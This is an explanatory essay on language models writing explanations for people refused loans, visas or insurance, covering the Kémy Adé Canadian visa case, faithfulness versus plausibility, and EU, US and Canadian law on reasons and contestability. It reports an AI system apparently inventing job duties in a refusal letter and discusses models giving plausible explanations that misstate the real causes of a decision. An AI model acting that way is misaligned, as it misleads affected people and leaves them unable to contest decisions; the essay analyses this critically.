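# Explanations that language models write for people affected by a decision

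## Who decides, who explains and who reads the explanation

An organisation that refuses someone a loan, a job, a benefit or a visa usually explains why in writing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of these explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes the practice as growing where systems that apply fixed rules reject requests. The *decision-maker* is the organisation or official who makes the decision and is accountable for it. The *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation, whether or not it also made the decision. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, who usually doesn't run the system or see how it works.

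One such person, Kémy Adé, received a letter in late February 2026 refusing her application for permanent residence in Canada. Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was then a postdoctoral fellow at McMaster University. The stated reason was that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The letter listed duties including wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting. Adé had never done such work or put it in her application, as the immigration lawyer Deidre Powell recounts in a newspaper column (Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*).

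The Toronto Star broke the story in March. In a disclaimer in the refusal letter, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) disclosed its use of generative AI, apparently for the first time in a refusal. The disclaimer also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Star's report as quoted by haroldbasset on the technology forum Slashdot in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. When the Star asked, the department again said that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026). Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. Published accounts don't report what happened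 next or what the officer had been looking at, which Vukelic also wanted to know.

The department's own policy suggests that the invented duties could have come from an AI-generated summary. In IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister dated 12 February, officials state that the department does not allow generative AI in support of decisions on applications. They also list summaries among its uses of generative AI. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, puts creating summaries and producing documents among administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. But a summary stays outside the decision only if the officer goes back to the file. If the officer reads the summary instead, whatever the model made up can become the reason for the refusal.

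The letter could have come about in at least two ways. A model may have summarised Adé's file badly, and an officer who trusted the summary may have refused her because of the mismatch. The letter would then give the officer's real reason, but that reason would be false. Or the officer may have refused her on some other ground, which the letter never mentions, and a model drafting the letter may have added the robot panels. The disclaimer is compatible with both. Adé could prove that the duties were wrong, but she could not tell from the letter whether correcting them ought to change the result.

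### What there is to check the text against

How far anyone could settle a question like that depends on who or what made the decision.

Suppose a language model itself decides on a loan application. It refuses the loan and adds a paragraph of reasons, which researchers call a *self-explanation*. The lender can keep the application, the instructions to the model, the model's version and its output, but none of these records how the model reached its decision. The model computed both the decision and the paragraph using a vast number of learned parameters. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on self-explanations, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress that the model has no access to information about how it reached its answer, so the paragraph is unlikely to be genuine introspection. They add that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision.

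What remains is behaviour. Someone with access to the model can change a fact in the application, run it again and see whether the refusal stands, and researchers have built faithfulness tests on that idea. Herrewijnen and colleagues distrust most of them. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may go on giving the same verdict after the tester has deleted the very words it supposedly relied on. (That last result can also count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, as they concede.)

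A model's explanation is much easier to check when a rule system made the decision, because the rules show how the decision was reached. Arunkumar V encoded the eligibility rules for US public housing as ten features of an applicant, which gives 2,304 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to go through every one. For each denial, the computer can list every minimal set of facts that was enough to cause it, and an explanation can be compared with that list. However, the encoding simplifies the regulations and leaves some provisions out, and the record will be wrong if a clerk typed in the wrong income.

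A classifier, a statistical model that has learned from past cases, falls somewhere in between. The lender can rerun it as often as it likes but can't read reasons directly from its weights. Analysts therefore use methods such as LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single case to estimate which inputs counted most, and the language model turns the estimates into prose. The estimates may misdescribe the classifier, and the language model may then misdescribe the estimates. Herrewijnen and colleagues quite like using language models to make technical explanations readable, but they warn that the prose can omit or invent causes, and they want a verification step before anyone reads it.

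When a model drafts reasons for a human official, the official's own reasoning is the hardest part of the decision to document. The application and the final letter exist, but the reasoning happened in the official's head, and any traces of it may not be kept. In *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), the Federal Court reviewed refusals that an officer had made with Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays application data and offers ready-made refusal reasons for the officer to adapt. Chinook is not a language model, but it raises the same problem of evidence. Officers could keep working notes in it, which a user manual compared to post-it notes, and every day the department deleted all the material the tool produced. Justice Battista held that such notes were not the officer's reasons. A court reviews the reasons the officer finally gives, and passing thoughts are at most marginally relevant. But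 the judge also said that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

A letter that a model drafted and an officer adopted can serve in law as the officer's reasons, but it is weaker evidence of what the officer thought than a letter the officer composed. A note the officer wrote before the draft existed would help show what the officer thought, and so would the officer's edits to the draft.

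Real systems also combine these arrangements. Canada uses a model to sort visitor visa applications before an officer opens them. The model can approve the eligibility part of simple cases but cannot refuse anyone. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is This Not Enough?* that officers do not learn the rules behind the sorting, according to the immigration department's impact assessment, so even a candid officer could not report what effect, if any, the sorting had.

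### A loan refusal

An explanation can be good in several different ways, and an invented case helps to separate them. A lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. An applicant earns 3,000 a month, and the lender's file shows payments of 1,350, which is 45 per cent. But the file still counts 300 a month for a car loan she has repaid, so her true figure is 1,050, or 35 per cent. The lender refuses her, and a language model writes the letter.

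*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that produced the decision. A letter that attributes the decision to payments of 45 per cent is faithful, even though the decision was wrong, because that number triggered the rule.

*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the letter gives her short credit history as the reason instead. She is 24 and got her first credit card last year, so this is what she expected to hear. But the rule didn't use her credit history. She may spend two years building a longer one, and she has no reason to check the debt figure, which is the only thing that went wrong.

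*Justification* means that the reasons support the outcome, given the evidence and the rules that bind the decision-maker. The Federal Court similarly asks that officials' decisions be justified in light of the law and the facts. The lender's refusal is not justified, because the rule is real but the evidence contradicts the number. An affected person could discover this from the faithful letter but not from the plausible one, which seems to me the main reason for them to care about faithfulness.

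*Contestability* is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. To contest the decision, she needs the 1,350 figure, preferably with the list of debts it is based on, and someone with the power to reopen the case. A letter stating only that she "did not meet affordability criteria" would be true but would give her nothing specific to dispute.

*Recourse* is what a person can change about their situation to get a different decision, assuming the first was correct. Here the advice would be to cut her payments by 150 a month, which would bring the recorded total down to 1,200, exactly 40 per cent. That would be bad advice for this applicant, because she needs a correction and would instead be paying off real debts to offset one that no longer exists.

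Even when the first decision is right, a true reason can fail to tell the applicant what she must change to be accepted. In a version of the example without the car loan, her payments really are 1,350, and the lender also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. She has been in hers for eight months. A letter that mentions only the debt gives a real reason for the refusal, but if she pays the debt down and reapplies next week, the lender will refuse her again. Arunkumar V found a language model leaving out a reason in the same way in a test case on public housing. Its explanation cited a family's assets but didn't mention the home they owned, which was enough on its own to disqualify them.

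Herrewijnen and colleagues also distinguish a faithful account of an incorrect output from a convincing account that misreports its causes, and they regard the second as the danger. They propose also judging self-explanations by *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They think explanations can be highly plausible and highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable. A doctor, for instance, might read a model's arguments for and against several diagnoses without assuming that they describe how the model works. The arguments are useful if they bring up evidence the doctor can weigh.

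I find this persuasive for the doctor but much less so for the person with the refusal letter. The doctor has the patient, the chart and the authority to disagree. The applicant is trying to find out why she was refused, and a good argument for refusing her is no substitute for the actual cause. The paper does extend actionability to people contesting automated decisions, though it cautions that self-explanations alone are not enough where a system acts autonomously and the stakes are high. According to the paper, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Given its doubts about whether self-explanations are faithful, and about the tests for faithfulness, the applicant cannot safely act on one until something outside the text supports it. The paper offers no experiment that would show otherwise. The problem is smaller with a rule system, because the decision-maker can check the explanation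 against the rules before sending it.

### The position of the affected person

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they would qualify for a loan can change the income figure and ask again, try a different chatbot, or ignore the answer. An applicant who receives a refusal letter has only the decision in her own case and the letter's explanation of it, and she cannot rerun the lender's system to check, for example, whether she would have been approved without her car loan.

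People in that position try to learn from other people's cases. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Canadian immigration forums on Reddit and compared them with the government's documents on the visitor-visa sorting system. The department reported that its algorithm was not difficult to interpret, and outside reviewers praised its decision tree for transparency. But on Reddit, applicants posted letters with generic grounds and asked strangers what the grounds meant. One wrote about a friend whom Canada had refused a transit visa for insufficient finances, although the friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Das and colleagues call this an *epistemic asymmetry*, because the department has the decision logic and applicants have to reconstruct it from anecdotes.

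Only about 5 per cent of the posts discussed visitor visas specifically, and people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, as the study acknowledges. I would not use it to estimate how many people are confused. It does show how people guess, and why guessing is a poor replacement for rerunning the system. Two applicants differ in their savings, nationality, family and travel history all at once, so an applicant can learn little from a stranger's approval about which of these mattered.

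The explanation also comes from the party the affected person may want to challenge. The lender or department picks the model, writes its instructions and decides which records to keep. Even if it acts in good faith, a letter that ends the correspondence saves it work. Karas and Asadi (2026) review Canadian court rulings in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* and conclude that a general complaint about a tool fails unless the applicant ties it to a concrete error in their own case. The department holds any surviving material that might show this connection. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a comment on *Mehrara* in Administrative Law Matters, says that applicants may learn "not much at all" about the technology. The applicants in that case still won because the officer's reasons failed to deal with the evidence they had submitted,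 which they could show from the reasons and their own application.

According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the department said that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. In Adé's case, reconsideration did at least reopen the file. But the error in her letter was about her own job, which she knew more about than the department did. If the model's letter had included an invented savings threshold or a false account of how the officer weighed her experience, she would have had nothing to compare it with.

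## Finding what the law requires the explanation to contain

A refused applicant has no general right to learn what a computer did in her case. Her rights come from data protection law, credit law, insurance law and the courts' supervision of officials, and each covers a different set of decisions. For each, it helps to ask whether the rule covers this decision, what the explanation must contain, who must provide it, and whether it arrives automatically or only on request. It also helps to ask whether the explanation must be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that really produced the outcome. The answer to that question varies a great deal.

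### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people most when no human takes part in the decision. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. It forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person a right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

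The word "solely" excludes many decisions from Article 22. The article doesn't apply, for example, if an official reads the file and decides, and a model only drafts the letter. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explains that the official's involvement counts only if they have both the training and the authority to depart from what the machine proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) widened the article further in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The agency that calculates the score may then owe an explanation,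 even though a bank sends the refusal.

CK, the applicant in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B had given her a score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and it argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. A federal court disagreed in October 2019, and its decision became final. D&B still gave her no more information, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, said it was satisfied.

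The Vienna court that heard the next round noticed that the information D&B had given CK showed very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought D&B should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether D&B was telling the truth. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the law required that much.

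On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful to how her data was processed, so a description of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough, nor would a list of sensible reasons for doubting someone's credit. CK must also be able to understand which of her data D&B used. The judges based these requirements on the right to contest a decision in Article 22, which they thought would not fully serve its purpose if people had to challenge decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

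D&B could not meet the duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judgment could easily lead organisations to use language models, which are good at turning a calculation into a short, readable paragraph. But the court also asked for an accurate account of the procedure, and a model can write a readable explanation that gets the procedure wrong.

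The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like D&B's, a national court could find an explanation sufficient if it tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Anyone with access to the system can test it directly, which is a practical advantage over a list of factors.

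CK has no such access, and the judgment does not give it to her. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for her to work out if it was accurate, and the ruling contains no such requirement. A separate part of Article 15 lets her check the personal data that went in. Her two results differed, and D&B has to explain how it reached the unfavourable one. If it objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. So somebody independent may eventually compare the explanation with the system, but only once a dispute is well advanced.

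The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as well. They were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) came out.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Parliament added Article 86 to the EU's AI Act late in the legislative process, partly to cover decisions in which a human takes part. *Article 86*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation makes the decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

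The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, assessing entitlement to public benefits and pricing life or health insurance, and it also covers migration. Systems are listed by purpose, and drafting a letter is a different purpose from evaluating a person, so a language model that drafts a refusal after a human has decided is probably not on the list. The human's decision would also not rest on the model's output, because the decision came first.

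It is less clear how much the output must influence the decision. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue for a looser test, because after SCHUFA a strict one would add little to the GDPR. They would include any use of a system that can by its nature substantially influence the outcome. On that reading, a lender could not avoid Article 86 by having an employee approve each score.

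The lender might instead rely on Article 6(3), which takes a system out of the high-risk class if, among other things, it doesn't materially influence decisions. Most commentators think this exemption limits Article 86 too. A decision-maker might then be able to defeat a request for an explanation by claiming that the system played a minor part. As a compromise, Wendehorst and Dorffner propose that the exemption should apply if the provider has validly taken the system out of the high-risk class, but that an organisation using a high-risk system shouldn't be able to avoid Article 86 by saying that it relied on the system only slightly in a particular case.

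Article 86 has no phrase as strong as "actually applied", but it does require an explanation of "the decision taken", and one that misstates the decision's main elements would hardly qualify. According to the preamble, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for a fully automated loan refusal, the main source of the right to an explanation is the GDPR.

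### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new Article 113, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which hold the main high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and none of the exceptions covers it, so on the plain wording of Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026.

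White & Case support that reading in general terms, describing the deferral as limited to Chapter III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) similarly stresses that the general date did not change. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says more broadly that the obligations of organisations using Annex III systems begin in December 2027. Taken literally, that would include the duty to explain. The difference is more in how the sources summarise the law than in any argued disagreement, and White & Case don't mention Article 86.

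The wording of the Act gives better grounds for doubt. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists classification among the rules that start in December 2027. Annex III already names the systems, so one could argue that Article 86 does not need the postponed rule. But that argument is awkward for anyone who thinks the Article 6(3) exemption limits Article 86, because they would be applying Article 6's exemption without its start date.

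Article 111(2) may be a bigger problem for applicants. It covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin to apply in December 2027. "This Regulation" applies to the operators of these systems, including the organisations that use them, only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every credit-scoring system now in use falls into this group, and changes made before December 2027 don't count. Read literally, the provision leaves Article 86 in force but applying to almost nothing, and a private lender that doesn't significantly change its system's design could stay outside Article 86 for years. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the exemption as covering the high-risk requirements, which might mean Article 86 still applies, but the provision itself refers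 to the whole Regulation.

Article 86 therefore formally applies now, and an applicant can cite it, but she would be unwise to rely on it alone before December 2027. She may not even know that a high-risk system is involved in her case, because the duty to tell her, in Article 26(11), is in the postponed sections. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that many people would learn of the system only from that notice. They would require the organisation to give some account of how it decided where there are objective signs of AI use, including how common it is in the sector.

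### Credit refusals in the United States

American credit law is the same whether a human or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify her of the decision, and must either include the reasons or tell her that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Telling her that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score is not enough.

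The official commentary on Regulation B comes very close to defining faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may cite only factors in that system and must include every principal one. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

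The commentary allows several methods for deciding which reasons were principal. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can yield different lists for the same person, so even an honest lender's "principal reasons" depend partly on which method it chooses.

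The law requires the reasons to be accurate but requires little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in circulars that they must give specific reasons for a refusal even if they use a complex algorithm. Lenders also can't just tick the nearest box on the government's sample form if it doesn't match the real reason. The Bureau can withdraw the circulars, which are guidance, but only Congress can remove the requirement of specific reasons, because it comes from the statute. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to rewrite parts of Regulation B dealt with discrimination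 and special lending programmes and didn't change the notice of reasons. In late 2026 lenders must still give specific reasons to people they refuse, regardless of the Bureau's current view of its circulars.

### Health insurance denials in the United States

The rules for explaining a denied health insurance claim depend on the type of coverage. Federal rules for most employer health plans apply whether or not AI is used. They require a denial notice to give the specific reasons and the plan terms behind them. If the plan considers the treatment medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgment or offer to do so free of charge. The patient can also ask for the documents relevant to her claim and compare them with the notice.

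Newer rules mostly concern who or what may decide. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled Americans under the federal Medicare programme. These plans must judge medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, and a suitable clinician must review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told the plans that software predicting how long a patient would need care could not by itself justify ending that care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another qualified professional. The state also requires a denial to state the criteria used and the clinical reasons.

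These rules place tighter limits on the decision than on the letter explaining it. A clinician who only glances at a model's draft before signing it may still formally comply, and the patient would have trouble proving how brief the review was.

### Reasonableness review in Canada

Kémy Adé's Canadian refusal letter listed job duties she had never had. She could challenge the refusal under law that applies equally to automated and human decisions. When someone challenges a federal official's decision, a court normally asks whether it was reasonable. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Vavilov*, the reasoning must be coherent and justify the outcome given the facts and the law. This test applies only to public bodies, so it would not help someone refused by a bank.

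Reasons for a visa refusal can be short. The court reads them together with the record, and may not uphold a bad decision by supplying better reasons than the official gave. If the official ignored or fundamentally misunderstood important evidence, the court can set the decision aside and send the case back, but only if the flaw is central to the decision.

The use of software has so far changed little in this analysis. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that Chinook, the department's processing tool, had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, with input that software had assembled, and held that the question was still whether the decision was reasonable. The outcome in *Mehrara* the following year also depended on how the officer had handled the evidence.

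### One false letter under each rule

The invented loan applicant was refused under a 40 per cent debt limit because the lender's file still counted a car loan she had repaid. Suppose she gets the clear and courteous letter that blames her short credit history, which is real but played no part in the rule.

If no human took a real part in the refusal, the lender breaches the GDPR as soon as it offers the letter as the explanation she requested, because the procedure "actually applied" did not use credit history. She may never find out, since the reason she was given fits the refusal, whereas CK had two results that contradicted each other. Her best chance is to ask for a copy of her personal data, which should show the payments of 1,350 a month and perhaps the car loan, even if the letter is misleading. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that EU consumer credit law also requires lenders to use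 accurate information about income and spending, so the mistake would give her grounds to challenge the assessment itself.

Article 86 would probably not cover the letter even after December 2027. The Act's definition of an AI system, which Osborne Clarke reproduce, requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a fixed 40 per cent limit does not do this. The language model meets the definition, but it only wrote the letter. If the lender replaced its rule with a classifier trained on past borrowers, the same letter would misstate the main elements of the decision, and Article 86 could cover it.

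In the United States, the letter plainly violates Regulation B. The violation would be hard to spot, because the government's sample form lists both "limited credit experience" and "excessive obligations in relation to income" as reasons for refusal. An examiner with the lender's file could tell which reason was true. If the debt figure came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of her report and dispute the car loan, even if she never learns that the letter was false.

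In the insurance version, a letter would tell a patient that her records show she can manage at home, when the insurer actually stopped paying on the recovery date a model had predicted. The letter would break federal rules for employer plans, which require the specific reason, and her claim file might reveal the prediction. In California, the denial would be unlawful if the tool made it, however good the letter. But if a clinician adopted the draft and the records can support it, the patient may find nothing in her file that contradicts it.

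A letter refusing a Canadian visa might cite low savings when the officer refused for some other reason. If the applicant's bank statements show ample savings, the court can set the refusal aside, as it could with a letter like Adé's. If her savings are low, the refusal will probably stand, because the court would be reviewing a reason that the evidence supports, and she would have little chance of showing that the officer had a different one.

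## Deciding what information would let someone challenge the decision

EU law treats an explanation as a means of contesting a decision, and American credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. Neither specifies which facts would let a refused applicant challenge the refusal successfully. The lender's letter could give her the data it used, her score, the smallest change that would have led to approval, or the grounds for the cut-off. Researchers disagree about which of these help, partly because they differ on what a challenge must prove.

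### Noticing a rule that looks wrong

The older argument for explanations is that people who can see what a model's decisions depend on can use common sense to notice an unreasonable dependence and object to it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) examines this argument using the example of a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the hospital's records was real, because asthma patients monitored their breathing, came in earlier and received faster treatment. But anyone who knew a little about asthma could tell that it doesn't protect people from pneumonia.

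This works only if the reader already knows something relevant. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even a specialist might not know whether the link was a discovery or an accident of the data. Intuition can also make a false pattern look sensible. A refused borrower would probably accept "short credit history" as a reason and dispute "choice of web browser", though either could be a mistake or a sound predictor. Organisations use machine learning partly to find patterns that nobody would have guessed, so the strangeness of a reason is only weak evidence of error.

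Noticing a problem is only one step in contesting a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Together, the submissions describe a process in which a person learns that there is a decision and that they can contest it, gets enough of an explanation to judge whether to do so, finds a way to have it reviewed, and receives a new decision. Many treated the explanation as essential but gave little detail about what it should contain. Most of the submissions came from universities and companies, so they are a poor guide to what refused applicants want. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether an explanation that helps someone decide to appeal would be enough for the appeal itself.

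### Three versions of the decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, supply much of the missing detail for one kind of challenge, in which the applicant argues that the decision-maker got her case wrong by its own standards. They take it as given that a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. They then separate three decisions, writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

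- The *normatively correct* decision is d* = y, where y is 1 if she would in fact repay and 0 if she would not.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for her true details, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those details repays, and τ (tau) is the lender's threshold.
- The *actual* decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ stands for the details in the lender's file and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability.

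If 84 out of 100 people with her true details repay and the approval threshold is 0.80, approving her is correct given those details, even if she later defaults. The lender knows only the decision it actually made, because nobody knows exactly what share of people with her true details repay, and a lender that refuses her never finds out whether she would have repaid.

An actual decision can therefore go wrong in more than one way. Freiesleben and colleagues rank four findings by how strongly each supports the affected person's case for a reversal.

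| Level | What is wrong | What can help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid, but the lender refused her | Relevant facts the system did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details and the lender's threshold call for a different decision | Wrong data in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for her or for someone with similar details | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a sound intuition |
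| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for her or for someone with similar details | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

If the data are correct, each of the lower three levels implies the ones beneath it. Normative contestability does not, because an applicant with every sign of a future default might still win the lottery and repay, which the lender could not have predicted from any available evidence.

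### Why an error nearby is not enough

Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are the standard ways of explaining a model's output without looking inside the model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that none of them gives a loan applicant sufficient grounds to overturn a refusal, even when her intuitions about lending are right.

They demonstrate the problem with counterfactuals on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. Their model refused someone who had asked for 1,344, and in the nearest counterfactual, it would have approved a request for 1,382. Borrowing 38 more should hardly turn a bad risk into a good one. If the two applications deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the applicant can't tell whether it is her refusal or the approval of the larger loan. The advice is also useless to someone who wants the original loan. It would fail a test of recourse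 validity, which requires that changing the cited facts would reverse the decision while the request stays the same.

The example is better evidence of what can happen than of what lenders' models usually do. The model was a deliberately overfitted decision tree that classified 68 per cent of the test applicants correctly. Since 700 of the 1,000 applicants were good risks, approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate.

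LIME's simpler model is a straight-line approximation to the outputs for many slightly altered applications, with a weight for each detail showing whether it pushed the estimate up or down. For the same German applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight, although larger loans are expected to be riskier. If that expectation is correct and the approximation fits closely enough, the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applications. But they can be wrong without affecting any decision. In an artificial example in the paper, the approval threshold is 0.50 and an applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.60. The model estimates it at 0.80, and its estimates fall where the true chances rise. LIME would reveal this backwards relationship, yet the model would correctly approve her and all similar applicants.

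An anchor is a short set of conditions that is enough to fix the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. For example, an anchor might show that the model refuses long loans to people with a certain type of current account, whatever else is in their applications. A loan officer might believe that good savings are enough to approve a long loan. If the officer is right, the model wrongly refuses at least some applicants who have both that type of account and good savings.

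The argument is less convincing for Anchors than for the other two methods. If a correct rule requires approval for everyone who meets its conditions, and the applicant meets them, then the decision to refuse her is wrong and she doesn't need an Anchor to prove it. The paper's counterexample avoids this case by using a person the rule doesn't cover. In practice, the hard part would be establishing the rule, since large debts or an unstable job could outweigh good savings.

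### Evidence about the applicant's own case

A worked example shows what would help her more. A lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above 0.80. The applicant earns 3,000 a month, but her file records 2,400. The lender has trained three models by the same process from different random starting points. All three are equally accurate on past applicants, and the lender uses model A.

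| Model | Score with recorded income of 2,400 | Score with correct income of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.86 |

She should start with the wrong income. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is right and the corrected details change its decision, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. Assuming the model is right helps the applicant, because the lender could dispute that only by doubting its own model. To use this argument, she needs the income figure in the file and a way to rerun the model with the correct one. The correction raises her score to 0.78, which is still a refusal. If it had raised her score to 0.82, she would not have needed another argument. If a letter gave her the recorded income but neither the threshold nor the result of a rerun, she couldn't tell how much the mistake mattered.

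She can then ask what the other models would decide. Models B and C would approve her and model A would not, a disagreement researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Only one of these decisions is epistemically correct on her details, so either model A is wrong or models B and C are, which means at least a third of the models are wrong about her. More generally, the probability that a model from this training process decides her case wrongly is at least the share of models that approve her or the share that refuse her, whichever is smaller.

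The order of these steps matters because the proof assumes correct data. With the wrong income, all three models refuse her, so a lender that compared them before correcting it would report complete agreement. Three models are also too few for a good estimate, since the smaller share can only be zero or a third. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models to be a random sample of the plausible ones, chosen without reference to her details. They show that small samples tend to understate the disagreement.

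Models can disagree in this way even when the lender has been careful. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, explain that any imperfect model makes some errors, and that training choices can shift those errors from one person to another while overall accuracy stays about the same. They propose measuring how much the models disagree about each person, which requires only retraining and comparing the results. Under their reading of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system would make this information available to the organisation using it. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give it to the applicant, who otherwise might never learn that her refusal depended on which model the lender happened to pick.

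*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity concerns whether an equally valid model could have given a different prediction, not whether the prediction is correct. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that even when many good models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that they disagree far less than worst-case analysis suggests. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal, but their proof establishes only a minimum rate of error. A two-to-one split among the models in favor of approval is a strong reason for someone at the lender to look at her case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal automatically.

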